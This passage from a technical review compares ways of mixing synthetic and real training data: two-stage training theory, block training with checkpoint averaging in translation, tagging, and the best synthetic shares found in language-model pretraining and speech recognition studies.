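### Why the error floor disappears

For linear regression, Li and Zou proved that two-stage training has no error floor of the kind that shuffled training has. Their upper bound adds up three sources of error:

- The error left over from the synthetic stage, measured against the generator's rule. It shrinks as the number of synthetic examples, M, grows.
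- The part of the mismatch δ that the real stage has not yet corrected.
- The noise in the real stage, which shrinks as the number of real examples, N, grows.

The second part is

$$\left\|\prod_{t=1}^{N}(I-\gamma_t H)\,\delta\right\|_H^2$$

where $\gamma_t$ and H are the step size and the variation of the inputs, as in the earlier formula for drift. In shuffled training, the model drifts towards the generator as this product shrinks. In two-stage training, the model starts the real stage near the generator's rule, and every real update moves it away. If the total amount of data grows at a fixed synthetic share, N grows as well and all three errors go to zero.

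In the example with y = 2x and y = 3x, suppose the inputs are all 1 or −1 and the step size is 0.1. Training on real data starts from a weight of 3, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 2. The weight is 2.35 after 10 real updates and 2.005 after 50. With a shuffled 1:4 mixture, the average weight stays at 2.8 however long the training runs.

The correction is slower in directions where the inputs rarely vary. If a direction has one hundredth of the variation, 50 updates leave 95 percent of the generator's mistake in place. In translation, the equivalent would be a mistake about a rare word, which a small set of real pairs seldom corrects.

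Li and Zou reset the learning rate to its initial high value when the real stage begins. Without the reset, the generator's influence on the model fades more slowly, but it still does not level off above zero.

In this example, the final weight is an average of the synthetic stage's estimate, with share $a = \prod_t(1-\gamma_t)$, and the real data, with share $1-a$. The share $a$ corresponds to $p$ in a shuffled mixture, and a longer real stage lowers $a$ just as a higher upsampling rate lowers $p$. The floor disappears because $a$ goes to zero as the real data grows. A developer who kept raising the upsampling rate as real data accumulated would also remove the floor.

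### When two stages beat real data alone

Training on real data alone has no floor either, so avoiding one doesn't prove that the synthetic stage is worth having. Li and Zou derived an exact condition for that. They compare two models that start from the same weights $w_0$ and go through the same real updates in the same order, one of them after a synthetic stage. Two-stage training has the lower expected error if and only if

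$$\|\mathbb{E}[w_M]-w_1\|_K^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(K\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_M)\big) < \|w_0-w_1\|_K^2$$

Here $w_M$ is the model at the end of the synthetic stage, $w_1$ is the true rule, and K measures how much of an initial error survives the N real updates. The left side is the surviving error of the synthetic starting point, made up of its bias and its random variation. The right side is the surviving error of the original starting point. The synthetic stage therefore has to improve the model where the real data is slow to correct it.

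With a single weight, inputs of 1 or −1 and noise of variance $\sigma_2^2$ in the synthetic labels, the condition becomes

$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{M} < (w_0-w_1)^2$$

Suppose the model starts from a weight of 0, the true weight is 2 and the noise variance is 30. If the generator's weight is 3, then δ² is 1 and the right side is 4, so the synthetic stage helps once it has more than 10 examples. If the generator's weight is 5, then δ² is 9 and no amount of synthetic data helps.

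N doesn't appear in this version of the condition. More real data makes the gain or loss from the synthetic stage smaller, but doesn't change whether that stage helps. At a step size of 0.1, twenty real updates leave 1.5 percent of the original difference in squared error.

### Good and poor generators

In Li and Zou's CIFAR10 test, the loss of shuffled training levelled off, while the loss of two-stage training kept falling and ended slightly lower. In their WikiText test, two-stage models came closer to models trained only on real text as training grew longer. Like the shuffled models, the two-stage models had seen less real text than the models trained only on it.

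In another experiment, the researchers kept the real text constant and varied the generator. They trained the 16.1-million-parameter model on 25 to 200 million synthetic tokens, then on up to 50 million real ones. They changed the quality of the synthetic text mainly through the sampling temperature. A temperature of T turns a ratio R between two tokens' probabilities into $R^{1/T}$, so a token that is 10,000 times as likely as another becomes about 460 times as likely at a temperature of 1.5 and only 10 times as likely at 4.

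| Synthetic text | Temperature | Length of the real prompt | Effect on loss after the real stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 32 tokens | Lower than with real text alone, and lower still with more synthetic text |
| Medium | 1.5 | 32 tokens | Somewhat lower, with the larger amounts of synthetic text |
| Poor | 4.0 | 4 tokens | Higher than with real text alone |

The poor text left the model worse even after it trained on real text, as the condition predicts when the starting point is worse than the original one. Text generated at a temperature of 4 with no cut-off on unlikely tokens must have been close to random, so the experiment doesn't show where between 1.5 and 4 the harm begins.

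The gains from good text come partly from longer training. A model with a synthetic stage processed up to 250 million tokens, while the model it was compared with processed at most 50 million. A baseline that repeated the real text a few times would have been harder to beat.

### Alternating blocks

A third schedule switches between real and synthetic data throughout training. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, used it for CUBBITT, an English-to-Czech system. CUBBITT trained on four blocks in order: real pairs, 58 million synthetic pairs, the real pairs again, and 7 million newer synthetic pairs. The researchers shuffled sentences within each block but not between blocks. They compared it with a second system trained on the same sentences, fully shuffled.

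When real and synthetic data alternated in blocks, translation quality rose during the real blocks and fell during the synthetic ones. Popel and colleagues evened this out by averaging the parameters of the last eight saved versions of the network, a technique called checkpoint averaging. The best average had six versions from a real block and two from a synthetic one. Averaging raised BLEU from 27.54 to 28.24, and combining it with block training improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. *CUNI Systems for the WMT22 Czech-Ukrainian Translation Task* (2022) describes a later system trained in the same way and gives 5:3 as the usual best ratio.

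Popel and colleagues attribute the gain from averaging to differences in how networks from the two kinds of block translate. Their average often produces a sentence that none of the eight networks had preferred, which happened for 988 of the 3,000 test sentences. Replacing those translations with ones from the unaveraged system cut the score to 27.65, almost its old level, while replacing the other 2,012 only lowered it to 28.13. A better balance between real and synthetic data is a weaker explanation, because shuffling the data at the 3:1 ratio that their best averages implied did not match the block system.

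Five professional translators also rated the systems from 0 to 10. Switching from shuffled data to blocks raised adequacy by 0.4 and fluency by 0.3. These gains are modest, but the comparisons of tagging by Caswell and Marie included no human ratings.

Later gains from block training are smaller. Jon, Popel and Bojar (2022), in *CUNI Submission in WMT22 General Task*, compared it with shuffled training again because a system from their university had gained nothing from blocks the year before. On the English–Czech development set, shuffled training scored 34.7 BLEU, blocks without averaging 34.8, and blocks with averaging 35.5. They also used that set to choose the best version of each model. On a separate test set, the best block system scored 21.1 BLEU and 0.625 COMET, against 20.9 and 0.621 for the shuffled system. When the only synthetic data was back-translated, block training beat shuffled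 training by 0.4 BLEU on the test set.

Jon and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to blocks that were too short. An average of eight versions saved every 5,000 updates covers 40,000 updates, so with shorter blocks it always includes versions from more than one block. With averaging, blocks of 20,000 updates scored 34.8 and longer blocks scored 35.5.

### Costs, failures and combinations

Tagging is the simplest of these remedies because it adds only one token per sentence and needs no tuning. But it requires knowing which examples are synthetic, and web collections contain unlabelled machine translations. Caswell and colleagues also found that tagging made no real difference for forward translation, where the machine writes the target sentences, and often lowered scores by about 0.2 points.

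In two-stage training, someone has to decide when to stop training on real data, and that stage can overfit the model or pull it towards the wrong subjects. Kocmi's Gujarati translator had 172,000 real pairs, slightly more than the translators in *Tag-less Back-Translation*, and finishing on real pairs alone damaged it badly. Tagging carries less of this risk. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) reports that marking each sentence with the collection it came from adapted a translator to a subject about as well as fine-tuning did, and gave better results on other text.

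Block training takes no longer than shuffled training, but the quality of the model depends on where in the cycle training stops. Jon and colleagues found that the model translated restaurant names and addresses most accurately towards the end of the blocks of real data.

Whether the gains from two techniques add up depends on whether they fix the same problem. Noise and tags both mark data as synthetic, and using them together scored 34.5 for German, slightly below either alone. For Romanian, a second round of back-translation with a better reverse model raised the tagged score from 33.0 to 33.4. It raised the untagged score by 0.2 on the same test but lowered it on the development set. The second round made no difference for German.

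Tagging synthetic data and finishing on real data have overlapping benefits. *Tag-less Back-Translation* trained a model with tags at a 1:5 ratio, then continued on real pairs alone. The best single checkpoint improved from 24.62 to 25.55, but with checkpoint averaging the gain was only 0.17, and the model remained 1.5 points behind the one trained on synthetic data first. Blocks and tags address the same bias in different ways. Jon and colleagues compared blocks only with an untagged mixture, so the small gain they found from blocks may disappear against a tagged mixture.

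## Synthetic shares in language model pretraining and speech recognition

Language model developers now pretrain on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens at a time. The developers of the Nemotron-CC dataset had a model rewrite two trillion tokens of web text, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026).

Pretraining on synthetic text lacks the protection of back-translation, because the model learns to predict the generator's own words. Even so, several recent studies found that a mix of real and synthetic text works better than real text alone. The best synthetic share in these studies ranged from about 12 percent to more than 60 percent.

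### Rephrased and textbook-style text

In rephrasing, the generator rewrites a human-written document, so most of the content still comes from a person. In textbook-style generation, it works from a topic or an outline and supplies the facts as well as the wording.

Kang and colleagues tested two styles of synthetic text. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rephrase web pages either as full articles like those on Wikipedia or as lists of questions and answers covering the whole page.

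One of their source pages is a web shop's advertisement for an intercooler, a cooling part for old Porsches. The article version turns the page's fragments into full sentences and keeps the figures. It also adds a closing recommendation that calls the part an ideal choice for owners who want better performance. In the question-and-answer version, the question is about the cooling area of the original part, and the answer is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

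For textbooks, the generator read a web page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book inspired by it. It then wrote each chapter, about 450 tokens long, from the outline alone. To add variety, Kang and colleagues asked for books for four audiences, from grade school students to experts. One outline, for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, lists the Gulf Coast League, a baseball league, as one of the team's two main training fields. The generator no longer had the web page when it wrote the chapters, so it had no way to correct this mistake.

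### What a thousand pretraining runs found

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real text was unfiltered CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from 15 collections, including Wikipedia, novels, research papers, court documents and film subtitles.

For models with 1 billion parameters, they described how the loss L falls as the number of training tokens D grows:

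$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term is the part of the loss that more data can remove. B sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, like the error floor in the regression examples. Kang and colleagues estimated B, β and E for each mixture from runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The resulting curves predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41 percent.

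The table compares each mixture with training on web text alone.

| Synthetic share | Rephrased text (either style) | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Lower loss | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | Lower loss, about the same as at 33% | Higher loss |
| 100% | No clear difference | Much higher loss |

At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rephrased text needed 5 to 10 times less training than a model trained on web text alone to reach the same loss. The loss curves are nearly flat by then, so this large saving corresponds to a small difference in loss. For example, suppose the loss is E + B/D^β, with illustrative values E = 2.5, B = 1 and β = 0.3, and D in billions of tokens. Going from 100 billion tokens to 1 trillion then lowers the loss from 2.75 to 2.63, so a mixture that lowers the loss by less than 5 percent can match the effect of ten times the data.

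Kang and colleagues fitted a similar curve for model size, with the data fixed at 50 billion tokens. With larger models, a 67 percent share of rephrased text became slightly worse than a 33 percent share, and the advantage of adding textbooks shrank. These trends come partly from extrapolating the curves from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters, far beyond the size of the models they trained.

To find the best share more precisely, they trained about 400 more models with ten shares between 0 and 100 percent. For article-style text, the best share was about 30 percent at every scale they tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs towards 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed lower than for rephrased text.

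The 30 percent figure is only approximate. The search included shares of 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between, and the nearest mixture in the main runs was 33 percent. The results suggest that the best share is somewhere between 20 and 50 percent.

They also rephrased the same pages with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to test whether a more capable generator produces better training text. Text from the 8B model was consistently better than text from the 3B model. The 70B model gave similar results to the 8B model for questions and answers and consistently worse results for articles. Each new model trained on only 5 billion tokens, at most a fifth of them synthetic, so a larger generator might matter more in longer runs with more synthetic text.

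### The evidence against strong model collapse

The theorem on strong model collapse implies that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. Kang and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for rephrased text at realistic scales. They fitted a formula with one term for model size and one for data to about 700 runs, and estimated the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. This remaining loss was lower for every mixture than for web text alone, and lowest for the mixture with 33 percent article-style text.

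The estimates of E are the weakest part of this argument, because E describes an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data. The formula gives textbooks alone a lower E than web text, although models trained only on textbooks did much worse in the actual runs. The measured losses are stronger evidence, and they also favour the mixtures with rephrased text.

The theorem and these results can both be right because they compare synthetic data with different kinds of real data. The theorem assumes that real examples follow exactly the rule on which the model is tested. The real data in this experiment is unfiltered web pages, with their menus, advertisements and fragments, so it also differs from the books and articles in the test collections.

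The regression example can include this second mismatch. Suppose the real data has a squared mismatch a with the test text, the synthetic data has a squared mismatch b, and the two mismatches are unrelated. The floor is then

$$(1-p)^2 a + p^2 b$$

| Synthetic share (p) | Floor if b = a | Floor if b = 3a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00a | 1.00a |
| 1/3 | 0.56a | 0.78a |
| 2/3 | 0.56a | 1.44a |
| 1 | 1.00a | 3.00a |

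The column with b = a has the same pattern as the rephrased text, where the two mixtures are equally good and both beat either kind of data alone. The column with b = 3a has the pattern of the textbooks, where a third helps, two thirds hurts and textbooks alone are much worse. The values of b are chosen to fit, so this is only an illustration. It doesn't explain why textbooks started to help only after 20 billion tokens. It also leaves out that rephrased text is made from the same web pages, so its mismatch probably overlaps with theirs, which would reduce the benefit of mixing.

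If the real data matches the test text perfectly, a is zero, the floor is p²b, and the theorem's conclusion holds again. Kang and colleagues have therefore shown that even large amounts of synthetic text don't always harm a language model, but they haven't tested the case where the real text is as good as the text the developer wants the model to predict.

They compared how often individual tokens occur in each training set and in the test collections. CommonCrawl matched the test collections most closely, and the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of tokens. If rephrasing corrects a mismatch between web text and the test collections, that mismatch must lie in something other than token frequencies, such as the structure of sentences and documents.

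### A higher best share on benchmarks

Niklaus and colleagues rephrased web pages into four formats: a math word problem with a worked solution, an FAQ, a table followed by a question about it, and a step-by-step tutorial. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, varying the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent. The rest was web text that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. The scores below are averages over the four formats on 12 benchmarks, which test knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, common sense, math and the use of tables.

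| Synthetic share | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 20% | 15.2 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 40% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 70% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

They describe a plateau from 60 to 80 percent, but the score at 90 percent is practically the same. In a separate test, the scores of identical set-ups with different random seeds typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so differences of 0.1 are not meaningful.

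The first 10 percent of synthetic text raised the score by 3.3 points, about twice as much as the next 80 percent did. This early jump suggests that the model was learning a format, since a benefit that came mainly from cleaner or richer content would probably build up more evenly. All four formats are more explicitly structured than ordinary web text, and three of them usually include questions and answers, as many benchmarks do.

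The results for individual benchmarks support this. When word problems from a smaller generator replaced half of the tokens, the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, rose from 34.5 to 53.8. This was by far the largest improvement and accounts for almost half of the average gain. Niklaus and colleagues themselves distinguish better pretraining data from data whose format resembles the benchmarks.

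Some real text was still necessary. They compared half-synthetic training with training on synthetic text alone, again using the smaller generator.

| Format | Synthetic only | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Models trained only on synthetic text did worse on common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description, they scored between 6.1 and 7.0, while models trained on half web text scored between 7.4 and 7.7. Web pages describe everyday events far more often than question lists and tables do.

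### Synthetic text when the real text runs out

In both studies so far, fresh web text was always available, so a developer could choose any share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, studied a developer who has a fixed amount of real text and enough computing power to train on it many times over. They also kept any outside language model from writing the synthetic text. Their method has five steps:

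1. Pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters on the real documents.
2. Find pairs of real documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method. A small separate model measures the similarity.
3. Train the pretrained model further, so that it writes one document of a pair when given the other.
4. Give it real documents and collect the new ones it writes.
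5. Pretrain a new model on both kinds. Each synthetic document appears once, and the real documents repeat until they fill the rest of the budget.

The generated documents depart much further from their sources than rephrased text does. The generator turned a post about coffee houses in San Diego into an essay on espresso machines and an article calling Café Lestat by far a stand-out, although the post had criticised that café's espresso.

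In the smaller experiment, the developers had 10 billion real tokens and a training budget of 200 billion. Synthetic text made up 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 or 50 percent of the budget. Perplexity on held-out text fell with each increase in the synthetic share, while accuracy on most question-answering tests peaked at about 37.5 percent.

At that share, average accuracy was 50.0 percent, compared with 47.7 percent when the real text was repeated 20 times. A model trained on 200 billion different real tokens reached 53.2 percent, so the synthetic text provided 42 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

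False statements are one likely reason the two measures diverge. Yang and colleagues had a language model check samples of the documents, and it found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic ones and 1.8 percent of the real ones. A model still learns which words tend to follow each other from a false sentence in natural English, which lowers perplexity, but it also learns a wrong answer, which only matters when a test covers that fact. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

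The larger experiment had 50 billion real tokens and a budget of 1 trillion tokens. A synthetic share of 12.5 percent gave the best results on every measure except perplexity on one set of stories. The experiment included only shares of 0, 12.5 and 25 percent because each run was expensive, so the optimum could be anywhere between 0 and 25 percent. The best share was lower than in the smaller experiment, even though the synthetic text was better, with factual errors in only 8.7 percent of documents. The larger experiment had five times as much real text, so synthetic text had less to add.

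*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation (Yang, 2026), extends the larger experiment to a 6-billion-parameter model with a synthetic share of 25 percent. The synthetic text provided 58 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text, compared with 48 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Yang concludes that larger models can make better use of the extra information in synthetic text.

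Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models doing better with less synthetic text. Repetition may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues could always use new web text instead of synthetic text, while the alternative in Yang's experiments was another pass over documents the model had already seen many times. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit after fewer repetitions, so a larger model would gain more from replacing some of those passes with new synthetic text, even if that text contains errors.

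### Why the best shares differ

| Study | Size of the trained model | Total tokens | Real text | Synthetic text | Measure | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2–1 billion | 1–50 billion | Unfiltered web pages | Rephrased pages | Loss | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2–1 billion | 1–50 billion | Unfiltered web pages | Textbooks | Loss | Often below 5%, higher in larger runs |
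| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | Educational web pages | Pages rephrased into four formats | Benchmarks | 60–90% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion | 10 billion tokens, repeated | New documents on related subjects | Question answering | About 37.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion tokens, repeated | New documents on related subjects | Question answering and perplexity | 12.5% |
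| Yang | 6 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion tokens, repeated | New documents on related subjects | Question answering and perplexity | 25% |

The choice of measure probably explains most of the gap between 30 percent and 60 percent or more. Loss on human text rises with every habit a model picks up from the generator, including harmless ones like always starting with a question. Most of those habits don't affect benchmark scores, which improve when a model is familiar with questions and answers. Yang and colleagues found the opposite within a single experiment, where the best synthetic share was higher for perplexity than for question answering. Their generator wrote ordinary web documents with many factual errors, so its output resembled the perplexity tests more than the question-answering tests.

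The real text used for comparison also matters. For each of four text collections, Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the training tokens with tutorials made from that collection.

| Collection | Original text only | Half tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rated low for educational value | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Web pages rated high for educational value | 11.8 | 14.3 |
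| DCLM | 13.8 | 13.7 |

The same prompt and generator added 2.5 points to one collection and nothing to DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection that scored best on its own. The poorest pages gained less than a point, so the gain doesn't simply shrink as the original text gets better. But a developer who already has text like DCLM would learn little from the 2.5-point gain.

Cosmopedia consists of textbooks and similar documents that another language model wrote from scratch. Its low benchmark score in Niklaus and colleagues' study agrees with Kang and colleagues' poor results for textbooks, which were measured by loss. The results for rephrased text, however, depend on the measure. Rephrasing an existing document gives the generator facts and variety that it would otherwise have to produce itself.

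Generator size explains less of the variation in scores. Niklaus and colleagues rephrased pages into word problems with Gemma 3 models of five sizes. Training on the 270-million-parameter model's text gave a score of 13.8, compared with 15.3 for the 1B model's text and 14.8 for the 27B model's. When they trained larger models, of up to 6.2 billion parameters, scores were at most 0.4 points higher with a 12B generator than with the 1B one. Like Kang and colleagues, they found that a generator needs a minimum level of ability, but they put it at about 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The one exception was a long, complicated rewriting prompt, for which a 4B model did better than the 1B model.

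Variety mattered more than correctness. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 word problems from each of several generators.

| | SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Qwen 3 (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Different openings (first ten characters) | 1,897 | 40 |
| Outputs without a single digit | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct equations | 57.3% | 78.9% |
| Average benchmark score of the trained models, all four formats | 16.6 | 14.5 |

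Qwen 3 followed the instructions almost perfectly, but three quarters of its outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 often ignored the request for mathematics and made many more arithmetic mistakes, yet models trained on its text did better. Similarly, in back-translation, translation models learned more from sampled sentences, which were varied and sometimes wrong, than from the more regular sentences produced by beam search. Variety may not fully explain SmolLM2's advantage, because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks.

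The usefulness of synthetic text also depends on the generator's own training. The generators in the first two studies had trained on far more text than the models that learned from their output, so their rephrased pages can contain knowledge from real documents that the new models never saw. Yang and colleagues ruled this out by training the generator only on real text that the final model also had, and the best synthetic shares in their large runs were lower. A high best share can therefore partly reflect knowledge passed on from a stronger model, and that gain would end once the new model caught up.

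### Speech recognition

The air traffic control experiment from the discussion of upsampling also had its lowest error rate at 30 percent synthetic speech. The match with Kang and colleagues' figure for rephrased text is probably a coincidence, because a generator affects the two kinds of model differently. A speech recogniser learns to predict the transcript of a recording. When a text-to-speech model generates the recording from a sentence that a person wrote, only the input is synthetic, as in back-translation. The recogniser may become too used to clean artificial voices, but unlike a language model trained on generated documents, it doesn't learn to produce the generator's errors.

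In that experiment, a larger synthetic share also meant less training on real recordings, and pretraining studies with a fixed token budget have the same problem. In the runs by Niklaus and colleagues, a synthetic share of 90 percent left 2.1 billion real tokens out of 21 billion. That comparison is still useful to a developer who has plenty of web text and must decide how to fill a limited budget. Someone with a few hours of transcribed radio traffic would use all of it and needs to know how much synthetic speech to add, which a fixed-budget comparison doesn't show.
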